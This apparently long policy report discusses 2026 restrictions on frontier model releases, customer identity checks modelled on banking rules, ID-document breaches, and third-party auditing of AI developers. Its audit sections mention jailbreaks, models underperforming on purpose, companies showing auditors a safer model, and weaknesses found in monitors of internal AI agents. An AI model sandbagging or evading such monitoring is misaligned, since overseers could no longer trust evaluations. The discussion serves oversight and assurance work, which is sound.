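The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy then asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had made such a request before an American company launched a model. In its June 26 announcement, OpenAI said it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean only that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were, but TechSpot's *OpenAI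 GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026) cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, and says the criteria were unclear.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release by July 8. OpenAI had said a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models, but it agreed to one. Fable 5 was still offline at the time, which must have made refusing look risky.

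Here officials appear to have judged the customers themselves, without published rules like those banks follow when judging their own customers. An official may know that a company has links to a foreign intelligence service when OpenAI does not, but a customer who fails such a test cannot easily find out why.

### Identity, residence and nationality

A provider can establish a customer's identity, place of residence or nationality (the country of which they are a citizen) without learning the other two. Suppose a Canadian living in Denver on a work visa shows Persona her Colorado driving licence, and her face matches the photograph. The provider now knows her name and has good evidence that she lives in Colorado. It still doesn't know her nationality, because an ordinary American driving licence does not state whether its holder is a citizen.

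| What the provider sees | Identity | Residence | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Yes, if a selfie matches | No | Yes, though the person may have a second passport |
| Ordinary US driving licence | Yes, if a selfie matches | Home state when the licence was issued | No |
| Residence permit | Yes, if a selfie matches | Permission to live in the issuing country | Usually, and the holder is normally a foreigner there |
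| Internet address | No | Present location, unless the user disguises it | No |
| Payment card | A name at most | Country of the bank | No |
| Company registration | The company's | Where the company is registered | No, and nothing about the staff |

OpenAI can check a person's identity thoroughly without learning their nationality, because the document it requires must show their full name, date of birth and photograph, but not necessarily their citizenship. The country that issued the document can still matter. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify someone living outside Russia. A provider that refused all Russian passports would exclude a Russian dissident living in Berlin, but not a Russian agent with a genuine Cypriot passport.

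Export law does not treat every citizen of another country as a "foreign person". It treats a Canadian with permanent US residence (a "green card") much like an American. A provider using the usual legal definition would therefore need to check immigration papers as well as passports.

With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have screened its direct users by asking each for a passport or proof of permanent residence and opening the models only to those who qualified. Its contractor, Persona, could already read the documents. But Fable 5 was a product for hundreds of millions of people. If Persona could check a million people a day, checking 200 million would take 200 days, and the controls lasted 18 days. Many Americans have no passport and would need other proof of citizenship.

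Anthropic could instead have asked users to declare their citizenship on screen. That would take a few seconds, but a spy would lie, and a company facing criminal penalties has little reason to base its defence on unverified answers.

Business customers would be even harder to screen. A hospital with 4,000 staff may have one account, so Anthropic would have to rely on the hospital to sort employees by nationality and keep the list current. Businesses that build applications on Fable 5 would have to check their own users in the same way.

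Such a system would also be a poor defence against the danger Lutnick described. Foreign intelligence services could get round it by using recruits, stolen accounts or resellers. A nationality check would most reliably exclude honest foreigners. If the concern is military intelligence in a few countries, a provider would do better to trace the ownership and funding of customers who want the most dangerous abilities, and to monitor how they use those abilities.

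### Changes since the controls ended

Anthropic added its business check between June and August. OpenAI has tightened restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. OpenAI also says Daybreak is not available in every region. These measures concern organisations and places, and neither company's published verification rules ask customers to state their citizenship.

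Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test their safeguards before release. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores four things: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Fable 5 might have stayed online if the government had accepted such a scale, although a company grading the faults in its own product has an interest in low scores.

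Customers with foreign employees now have to plan for another such order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. With a list of its Canadian developers, Legion could have moved them to an older model within the hour, but that would have helped only if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for everyone else.

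## How well do identity checks work, and what do they cost users?

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but nobody can say with confidence how much crime the checks prevent. The usual measure is the share of criminal money that authorities seize. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite estimates of 0.2 percent from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and 1.1 percent from Europol, the EU's police agency. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put the effect on criminal finances below 0.1 percent.

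The costs are much larger than the seizures. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's comparison of about $3 billion recovered each year with more than $300 billion in compliance costs. A survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools, put the worldwide cost at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier.

### Why the banking figures are disputed

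Researchers need to know how much criminal money exists to work out the share that authorities seize, but the total is hard to estimate because criminals don't report it. Michael Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, calls the global figures "facts by repetition". Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive.

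Seizures are also a poor measure of success. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred nearly all laundering would produce very few seizures, while a bad one might recover large sums because there was so much to find. Pol's comparison of costs with recoveries leaves out any crime that the rules deterred, so it would undervalue rules that work mainly by deterrence.

Investigators use the reports banks file. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six agencies about the years 2015 to 2018. At every agency, most respondents had used banks' reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72 percent of respondents had used them in existing ones. The tax authority's criminal investigators reported in 2023 that in over 83 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution, the main suspect had a related filing. That figure doesn't show how often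 the filings helped, because a filing about a suspect may have contributed nothing to the case.

Judge and Kashyap conclude that the American system is clearly better than no rules but falls far short of its potential. Banks and other firms filed 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996, and it is hard to tell how many of the additional reports are useful. El Khoury (2026) writes in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* that decades of global effort have not meaningfully curtailed money laundering.

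These figures concern the whole system of reports, fines and prosecutions, but two field experiments tested the customer check itself. In one, researchers emailed thousands of requests to firms that set up shell companies. According to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, firms failed to demand proper identification in 48 percent of the replies and asked for no documents at all in 22 percent. Firms in poor countries often followed the international standard more closely than firms in rich ones.

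In *Banking bad*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up a dozen companies and sent over 15,000 emails asking 5,000 banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies came from countries associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Under the rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely, but the abstract published with the replication data describes the effect of risk on the banks' behaviour as small.

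A law that requires AI companies to carry out enhanced due diligence could fail in the same way. Regulators could test this by repeating the experiment with AI providers, sending them applications from fictitious customers, some plainly suspicious.

### Screening millions of accounts for a few attackers

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which malicious users hold 1,000. Its screening flags 80 percent of the malicious accounts and 1 percent of the honest ones. That comes to 800 malicious accounts and 99,990 honest ones, so only about one in 126 flagged accounts is malicious.

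Now suppose the provider screens only people who apply for a dangerous capability, such as help writing working cyberattacks. Of 20,000 applicants, 100 are malicious. The same screen correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 199 other applicants, so more than a quarter of its flags are right.

| | All accounts | Applicants for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
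| Malicious people among them | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 99,990 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.8% | 28.7% |
| Malicious people missed | 200 | 20 |
| Staff needed for a year, at half a day per flag | 229 | 0.6 |

The difference comes from the base rate, p, which is the proportion of malicious people in the group. If the screen catches a share s of malicious people and wrongly flags a share f of honest people, the share of flags that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). Here s and f stay the same, while p rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. To achieve the same share of correct flags when screening all 10 million accounts, the provider would have to cut its rate of wrong flags from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent.

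An analyst can telephone the clients of 279 flagged applicants. With 100,000 flags, the provider would probably suspend accounts automatically or review each one only briefly. A mistake also does less damage in the smaller group, because an applicant who is refused the dangerous capability can keep using the ordinary model. If the provider repeated the screen every month and the errors fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 11 percent of honest users within a year.

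These numbers are invented, and an 80 percent catch rate is generous for a check based mainly on documents, since a passport doesn't show what its owner plans to do. The narrow check also doesn't cover the 1,000 malicious users with ordinary accounts, whom the provider has to catch by monitoring. But the calculation is still a strong reason to reserve document checks for high-risk access.

### Evasion, and what checks still achieve

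Stolen identities, shell companies and resold accounts weaken identity checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers the similar problem of screening chip buyers, warns that automated screening depends on its data and may miss sophisticated buyers hidden behind complex corporate structures. AI also makes forgery easier. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, reports that FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 about fraudulent documents designed to defeat identity checks.

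A determined user can also switch from hosted models to a capable open-weight one. Judge and Kashyap describe a similar pattern in finance, where launderers rely disproportionately on the weakest link. As American authorities scrutinised banks more closely, launderers could move their money through less closely supervised businesses, such as money-transfer firms. But launderers still need somewhere to put the money, while a hacker with a good enough open-weight model may no longer need a provider.

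Supporters reply that identity checks can be useful even if many people get past them. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) makes this argument for banking, where anti-money-laundering (AML) rules force criminals into expensive detours, an added expense the blog calls an "AML tax".

Some evidence on identity checks comes from the market in false social-media accounts. Online platforms often require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and dealers sell access to numbers for this purpose. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the prices for a year, to July 2025. One verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, according to *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to the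 cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

At those prices, phone verification for the 24,000 false accounts in the distillation campaigns would have cost about $118,000 in Japan and $2,400 in Britain. A company trying to copy a leading model could easily pay either amount, but the higher one would discourage many small-time swindlers. The study does not separate the effect of identity rules from that of SIM prices, and it tested phone codes, not passport checks. It also found that on platforms such as Facebook, a buyer can register an account in one country and use it in another, so a provider will gain little from careful checks in Japan if its checks elsewhere are lax.

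Identity checks also help a provider recognize repeat offenders, and they give the police a name to start from when they trace an attack to an account, even if the name belongs to a victim of identity theft. Both benefits require the provider to keep some record of who its customers are, and thieves may try to steal that record.

### Stolen identity documents

In 2026, hackers broke into IDScan, a Louisiana company whose clients include entertainment venues, car-rental firms and cannabis shops. Staff scan a visitor's licence at the door, and IDScan stores the scan in its cloud. The company told state authorities that the breach affected an estimated 13 to 15 million people and that the hackers had access for at least five months (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). IDScan learned of the theft around September 1, partly from the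 FBI.

The sellers claimed to have far more, advertising some 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). IDScan posted a notice on its website but included an instruction that kept search engines from listing the page.

Other companies have lost documents through contractors or staff. In 2025, Discord, a messaging platform, said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages, according to SecurityWeek. The same year, criminals bribed overseas support agents of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to hand over customers' data, including images of their identity documents. Encryption does little to prevent this kind of theft, because the bribed employees have permission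 to open the files.

Persona is the contractor that checks documents for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026, researchers reported finding part of its software exposed on the internet. Persona replied that this was an isolated test environment and that no personal data had leaked, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

The obvious remedy is to delete the images quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that when Discord tested Persona's service, Persona could keep the information for up to seven days. By contrast, EU and American banking laws both have five-year retention rules. An AI law that copied such a rule unchanged would create a large new store of personal data.

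McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the theft to renew debate about replacing stored images with tokenised records. A provider might keep only a record that a customer passed a passport check on March 3 and a code computed from the passport number and a secret key. If a banned customer returned with the same passport, the code would match. A thief who stole the codes without the key could not work out the passport numbers.

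Deleting a customer's photograph makes appeals and investigations harder, because nobody can re-examine it. A reasonable rule would be to delete the photograph once the customer passes the check, or, if the customer fails, when the time to appeal runs out. Files from appeals also need a deletion deadline, as the Discord case shows.

### Journalists, dissidents and people without papers

An identity document linked to an AI account can reveal what its owner is working on, as well as personal details such as a home address. For example, a journalist might ask a model to translate leaked papers about a ministry. If the provider knows her legal name and keeps her prompts, the ministry's lawyers may be able to demand both. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that authorities' requests to the company for data may cover the content of conversations as well as account records.

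Similar worries about banking go back half a century. After Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, the American Civil Liberties Union sued over privacy and freedom of association, but the Supreme Court upheld the law. Levi notes that the word "terrorism", which international rules use to justify some financial checks, is disputed because governments can use it to suppress minorities. A government could misuse AI checks in the same way by labelling a dissident's work as dangerous. The dissident may also avoid the model, and providers' statistics cannot include people who never sign up.

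Tiering would protect most of these users, because translating papers or drafting a leaflet doesn't require a dangerous capability. Ansari describes an intermediate option in which the provider authenticates each API account and keeps logs it can trace to that account, without full KYC. A provider can also limit how long it keeps the logs. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt for no retention. If a reporter needs a restricted capability to study malicious software, her newspaper could apply for access and keep the list of reporters itself, though the provider would then have to trust the newspaper's controls.

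The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people lack official proof of identity. Over half of them are children whose births were never registered. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about 80 percent of adults have an identity document, and in Niger the gap in ownership between men and women reaches 20 percentage points. Identity rules already limit access to telephone service, where about 41 percent of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card.

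People with valid identity documents can also lose access. Banks often close the accounts of customers they consider risky, including charities, a practice called de-risking. Levi writes that these closures are seldom linked explicitly to any reduction in crime. A model provider that faced heavy fines for serving the wrong customer, and none for refusing the right one, would have the same reason to turn away customers from whole countries.

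A provider could take other evidence from people without accepted identity documents, such as confirmation from a university or hospital that knows them. This would take more staff time than scanning a passport, but it should be affordable if only applicants for restricted capabilities need checking. It would not help people who have neither the documents nor an institution to vouch for them.

### Wrongful suspension and small firms

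Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company overturned 42,000 of those, or about 11 percent. In the previous six months it had banned 1.45 million accounts, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports 52,000 appeals for that period, of which 1,700, or about 3 percent, succeeded. Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, while bans rose about eightfold. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

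The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they do not measure how well identity checks work. The number of reversals also does not measure how many bans were wrong, because both fraudsters with many banned accounts and honest users who switch to a competitor may never appeal. Even so, 42,000 reversals in six months is enough to justify a right of appeal.

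Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that banned Claude users on individual plans can still log in to export their data. That helps a student recover her notes, but a business whose product depends on the model needs the service back. Anthropic promises to answer appeals as soon as it can, but a legal duty to answer them should include a deadline.

The checks themselves are also more burdensome for small firms. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests background checks on particular employees and, for the riskiest models, access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities. If an application takes 60 hours of work, that is five hours per employee for the twelve-person Denver firm, but less than a minute per employee for a company with 5,000. The Denver firm also probably doesn't have a controlled facility.

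In *Diffusion of the Unproven*, a master's thesis on money-laundering rules, Looney (2012) argued that established companies use compliance requirements to keep smaller rivals out of the market. The same could happen among AI providers, since a start-up has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a verification department, but there is little evidence on how much this matters. One remedy is to have an approved third party verify a firm once and let several providers accept the result, though a mistake by that third party would then affect all of them.

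### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

McConvey (2026) argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan theft strengthens the case for privacy-preserving digital credentials. These let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without handing over a document.

Suppose a state licensing office issues a credential to a woman's phone. The credential lists her name, address, date of birth and the statement "over 18". The office attaches a long random number to each item, hashes each item together with its number, and signs the list of hashes with its secret key. Anyone can check the signature using the matching public key, but only the office can produce it.

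When a provider asks the woman's age, her phone sends the signed list, the statement "over 18" and its random number. The provider computes the hash, finds it on the list and checks the signature. It learns nothing from the other hashes, because it would have to guess their random numbers to test a possible name or address. The phone also signs a fresh challenge from the provider with a key stored in its hardware, so a thief who copies the exchange cannot reuse it.

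The signed list is unique to her, so two companies that compared their records could still tell that they had dealt with the same person. The office can prevent this by issuing her many single-use credentials. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the provider that she holds a validly signed credential containing the fact, without showing the credential.

The phone can also help the provider enforce bans. It combines a secret in the credential with the provider's name to produce a code that is always the same at that provider and different everywhere else. The provider can ban the code without learning the woman's name. But providers could not share a useful list of banned users, because each would have a different code for the same person.

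A credential cannot prove that the woman has good intentions or that she is the person typing, since she may have lent or sold the use of her phone. If she deceived the licensing office, the credential will contain false information under a valid signature. Police would receive only a code unless some trusted body could reveal the name behind it, and hackers could steal that body's records or a government could demand them.

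Many people would not have a credential. In countries that offer a digital identity for online use, only about 32 percent of adults told World Bank surveyors they had one. The share ranged from 5 percent in Bolivia to 81 percent in Turkey. People without paper documents would usually be unable to get a digital identity.

Credentials therefore work best for simple conditions, such as a minimum age or a limit of one account per person. The Denver firm's employees could use them to avoid sending twelve passport scans, but the provider would still have to call the hospital.

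## How would an outside body assess a foundation model?

People use "audit" for several kinds of work meant to answer different questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as a general term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI models and systems.

Suppose a provider promises in its safety framework that, for every release, staff will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon and the head of safety will approve the release in writing. An outside body could examine this provider in four ways.

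| Kind of assessment | Question | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the model do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a weapon? | The testers did not find the ability with the methods and time they had |
| Compliance audit | Did staff run the promised tests, and did the head of safety approve the release beforehand? | The provider kept its promises in the cases the auditor examined |
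| Adequacy assessment | Are the tests, filters and other measures good enough? | The assessor judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Certification against a standard | Does the provider or its product meet each requirement in a published standard? | It met them when the certifier looked, within the certificate's scope |

A provider can pass one of these assessments and fail another. For example, a provider whose model has little knowledge of biology would pass the capability test even if its head of safety had not signed the required documents. The adequacy assessment is the most useful to the public, but somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable.

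Outside testing is also not always a check on the provider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts as outside testing some work in which outsiders mainly supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Such work can improve the developer's own tests without independently confirming the developer's conclusions.

### An assessment from start to finish

The assessor and the provider first agree on the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against examining only the best-known product. A provider usually runs many versions of its models, including research models and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers, and the public chatbot may be the safest of them. The assessor should be free to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up, and should list in the report whatever the assessment left out.

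The assessor should next set the criteria, before seeing any results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three options for a compliance audit: apply the framework's text as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or rate how mature each process is. A control for the example provider might read "the head of safety approved the release before the first customer got access".

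Many companies' safety frameworks are too vague for an auditor to check compliance. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative", and Anthropic said in its 2025 framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. An auditor can't find a company in violation of a statement that it "may" do something. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies instead write if-then commitments that specify when they must consult an expert.

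The provider then gives the assessor access to systems, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the provider refuses a request without a good reason, the assessor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

Auditors also check whether the company follows the procedures in its documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist from an industry security group, tells auditors to obtain a full list of the models that the company built or changed during the period. They compare the list with the training logs, which makes it harder for staff to leave out a problematic model. They then choose a sample of the models and look for evidence that staff followed the security procedures for each one.

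The assessor interviews people to find out whether they work the way the documents describe. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides questions for each person with a responsibility, and a rubric that rates the process and its outcome separately. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or don't want to risk their pay, so Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and anonymous reporting.

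The assessor also runs its own tests and repeats some of the provider's. The provider should not see the test questions or train on them, since a later model could then pass by having learned the answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest including distinctive "canary" text in the questions, which would later reveal whether a company had trained a model on them. The assessor must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

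An assessor might find, for example, that the head of safety approved the release two days after launch and that testers got past the biology filter. The provider receives a draft of these findings and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence, and the assessor records any objections. The provider then draws up a plan to correct each fault. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's checklist, auditors should verify that accountable staff approved the plan and that the company tested the corrected model again.

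Homewood and colleagues list three ways to treat a provider's plans in the meantime: let everything proceed, delay certain actions until the provider complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. The second seems the most sensible, because a broken biology filter should hold up a release but a missing page in a training record probably should not.

The assessor then gives a verdict, with the reasoning behind it and the degree of confidence. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. A company will want to remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) would allow these removals, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether they affect the conclusions.

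After publishing a verdict, the assessor keeps watching for changes that could undermine it. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor settings that can change daily. The verdict should name the model version, safety settings and form of access to which it applies. If one of these changes materially, the assessor should flag or downgrade the verdict until somebody has reassessed the model. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

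### What an assessor can learn at each level of access

| Access | What the assessor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public API: prompts and answers only | How the product responds and whether its safeguards can be bypassed | Abilities that the safeguards conceal, and models the company uses only internally |
| Model versions without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | What users could do if the safeguards failed, and some signs that the model is underperforming on purpose | How the company trained the model and makes decisions |
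| Weights and internal activity | Further evidence of concealed abilities or of differences between tested and released models | Whether staff follow the company's procedures |
| Training data, logs, internal reports and interviews | Whether the company did what it claims | Matters that staff left out of the records and interviews |
| Employee-like access to live systems | How staff monitor and restrict the company's own AI agents in practice | Whatever the assessor lacks the time or permission to examine |

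According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user, and many of those given access before a release had only a few weeks or even days. The incidents of 2026 strengthened the case for deeper and earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument because it wants to be one of the embedded evaluators.

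METR tried out deeper access in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. The investigation at OpenAI that summer was more restricted than the label "embedded" suggests. METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days, but they could not query the model involved, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there were so many transcripts.

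Charnock and colleagues want these visits to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. They acknowledge that evaluators on site may overhear trade secrets. A company can limit this risk by issuing its own laptops, supervising the visitors and barring them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. They also acknowledge that evaluators may discover facts that expose the company to lawsuits, a risk that comes with any serious assessment.

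Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, reports that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised in September. Since companies use the same words for different arrangements, a published assessment needs to describe the access in detail. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes this among its conditions and also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

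### Why product certification fits foundation models badly

A foundation model has no single known use, unlike a gas cooker. The same model may draft a lease and write software for a water company, so no tester can try all its uses. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that experts can't easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and agree little on which risks matter most.

After the inspection, a provider can also loosen a filter, connect a search tool or send some users' requests to a different model without retraining anything. Any of these changes could make an earlier test result misleading.

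Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for advanced AI that are detailed enough for an auditor to apply. Some standards cover related matters. For example, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' independence and access, but neither defines what a model must achieve to pass.

The risk also depends on what customers build. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window might carry out the same task in pieces once a customer's software lets it run programs for hours. However, a model with worrying abilities may be fairly safe under tight controls. A certificate based on the model alone would understate the risk in the first case and perhaps overstate it in the second.

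An outside body could assess the organisation instead of each model, an approach Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed in an interview. A company's process for deciding on releases changes more slowly than its models, so one assessment can remain useful through several releases. It can also cover internal models that are never sold. Safety engineers have long taken this approach. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the Chernobyl disaster on human errors and violations of operating rules as well as on the reactor's design.

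Even a careful company can misjudge a new ability, and almost anything will pass an orderly approval procedure if nobody has set a limit on risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance together.

Assessors could also test a narrow claim instead of certifying that a model is "safe". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This avoids having to assess a model for unlimited uses, but a developer could choose claims that are easy to prove. Brundage and colleagues give the example of confirming that a company "thought about safety" before a release, which would be worth very little.

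Uses that arise later need their own assessments. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a model should have the finished tool examined, but the assessor will depend on someone having examined the underlying model.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies the organisational approach to AI by setting requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation must define its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its systems' possible effects on people and society, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists controls, any of which the organisation may leave out if it explains why.

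To certify a company, an outside certifier first studies its documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its documented system. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier normally returns every year.

An ISO 42001 certifier does not test whether a model will help somebody make a weapon, and the standard sets no limit on such help. Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, so two certified providers can tolerate very different dangers. The certificate may also cover only part of the business. A provider could certify the service it sells to companies and leave out the research department where its newest agents run. Auditors following the Cloud Security Alliance's checklist therefore collect any ISO 42001 reports and confirm that past audits covered the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems.

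The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and reviews them regularly. A customer who wants to rely on it should ask for the statement of scope and the list of controls the company left out.

### AVERI's proposal for frontier AI auditing

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported its launch on January 15 in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote that month with contributors from many other organisations, proposes audits that verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

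The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The proposal is for developers that keep their model weights private and whose models are at most a year behind the best. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Work involved | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
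|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions and some internal documents | Testers found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to model internals, internal records and many interviews | The company's test results held up when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
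| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring systems or hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

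The level describes how confident the auditor is in its findings, regardless of how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a provider's safeguards are very poor. The public would therefore learn very little from a headline that a company "achieved AAL-2" unless it also gave the auditor's conclusion.

The levels differ most in how far the auditor must trust the company. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only during emissions tests. An AI company could similarly give auditors a safer model than the one it sells. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word that the two models match, while an AAL-2 auditor checks. Only the top two levels are designed to catch determined deception, which financial auditors have often failed to detect.

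Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought that, with prompt investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, perhaps for checking an agreement between the United States and China. Both dates are uncertain because the top levels need reliable ways to account for a company's computing power and detect tampered hardware.

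METR's visit to Anthropic in March does not fit neatly on this scale. The evaluator had deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but a three-week review of one group of monitoring systems is much too short and narrow for AAL-2. The levels don't determine who should pay for such audits or who should license the auditors.

### One claim from evidence to verdict

Suppose a provider claims that its safeguards stop novices from getting dangerous biological help. The assessor first has to make this claim testable. A novice could be an adult with no biology training beyond school. Dangerous help could mean an answer that a panel of specialists judges would get such a person past an important obstacle to making a weapon. No test can establish that safeguards never fail, so the assessor also needs a limit on how often they may fail. In this example, the provider's framework requires that fewer than 1 in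 100 attempts succeed.

The assessor first tests a version of the model without safeguards. If that version can't give dangerous help, the model's lack of knowledge protects the public, and the claim about safeguards remains unproven. Suppose it does give dangerous help. The assessor then recruits 300 novices, who each spend an hour trying to get such help from the public version, using any trick they can think of or find online. Specialists read the transcripts and find no dangerous answers.

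The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the safeguards fail in a proportion p of attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The assessor looks for the value of p at which such a lucky result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

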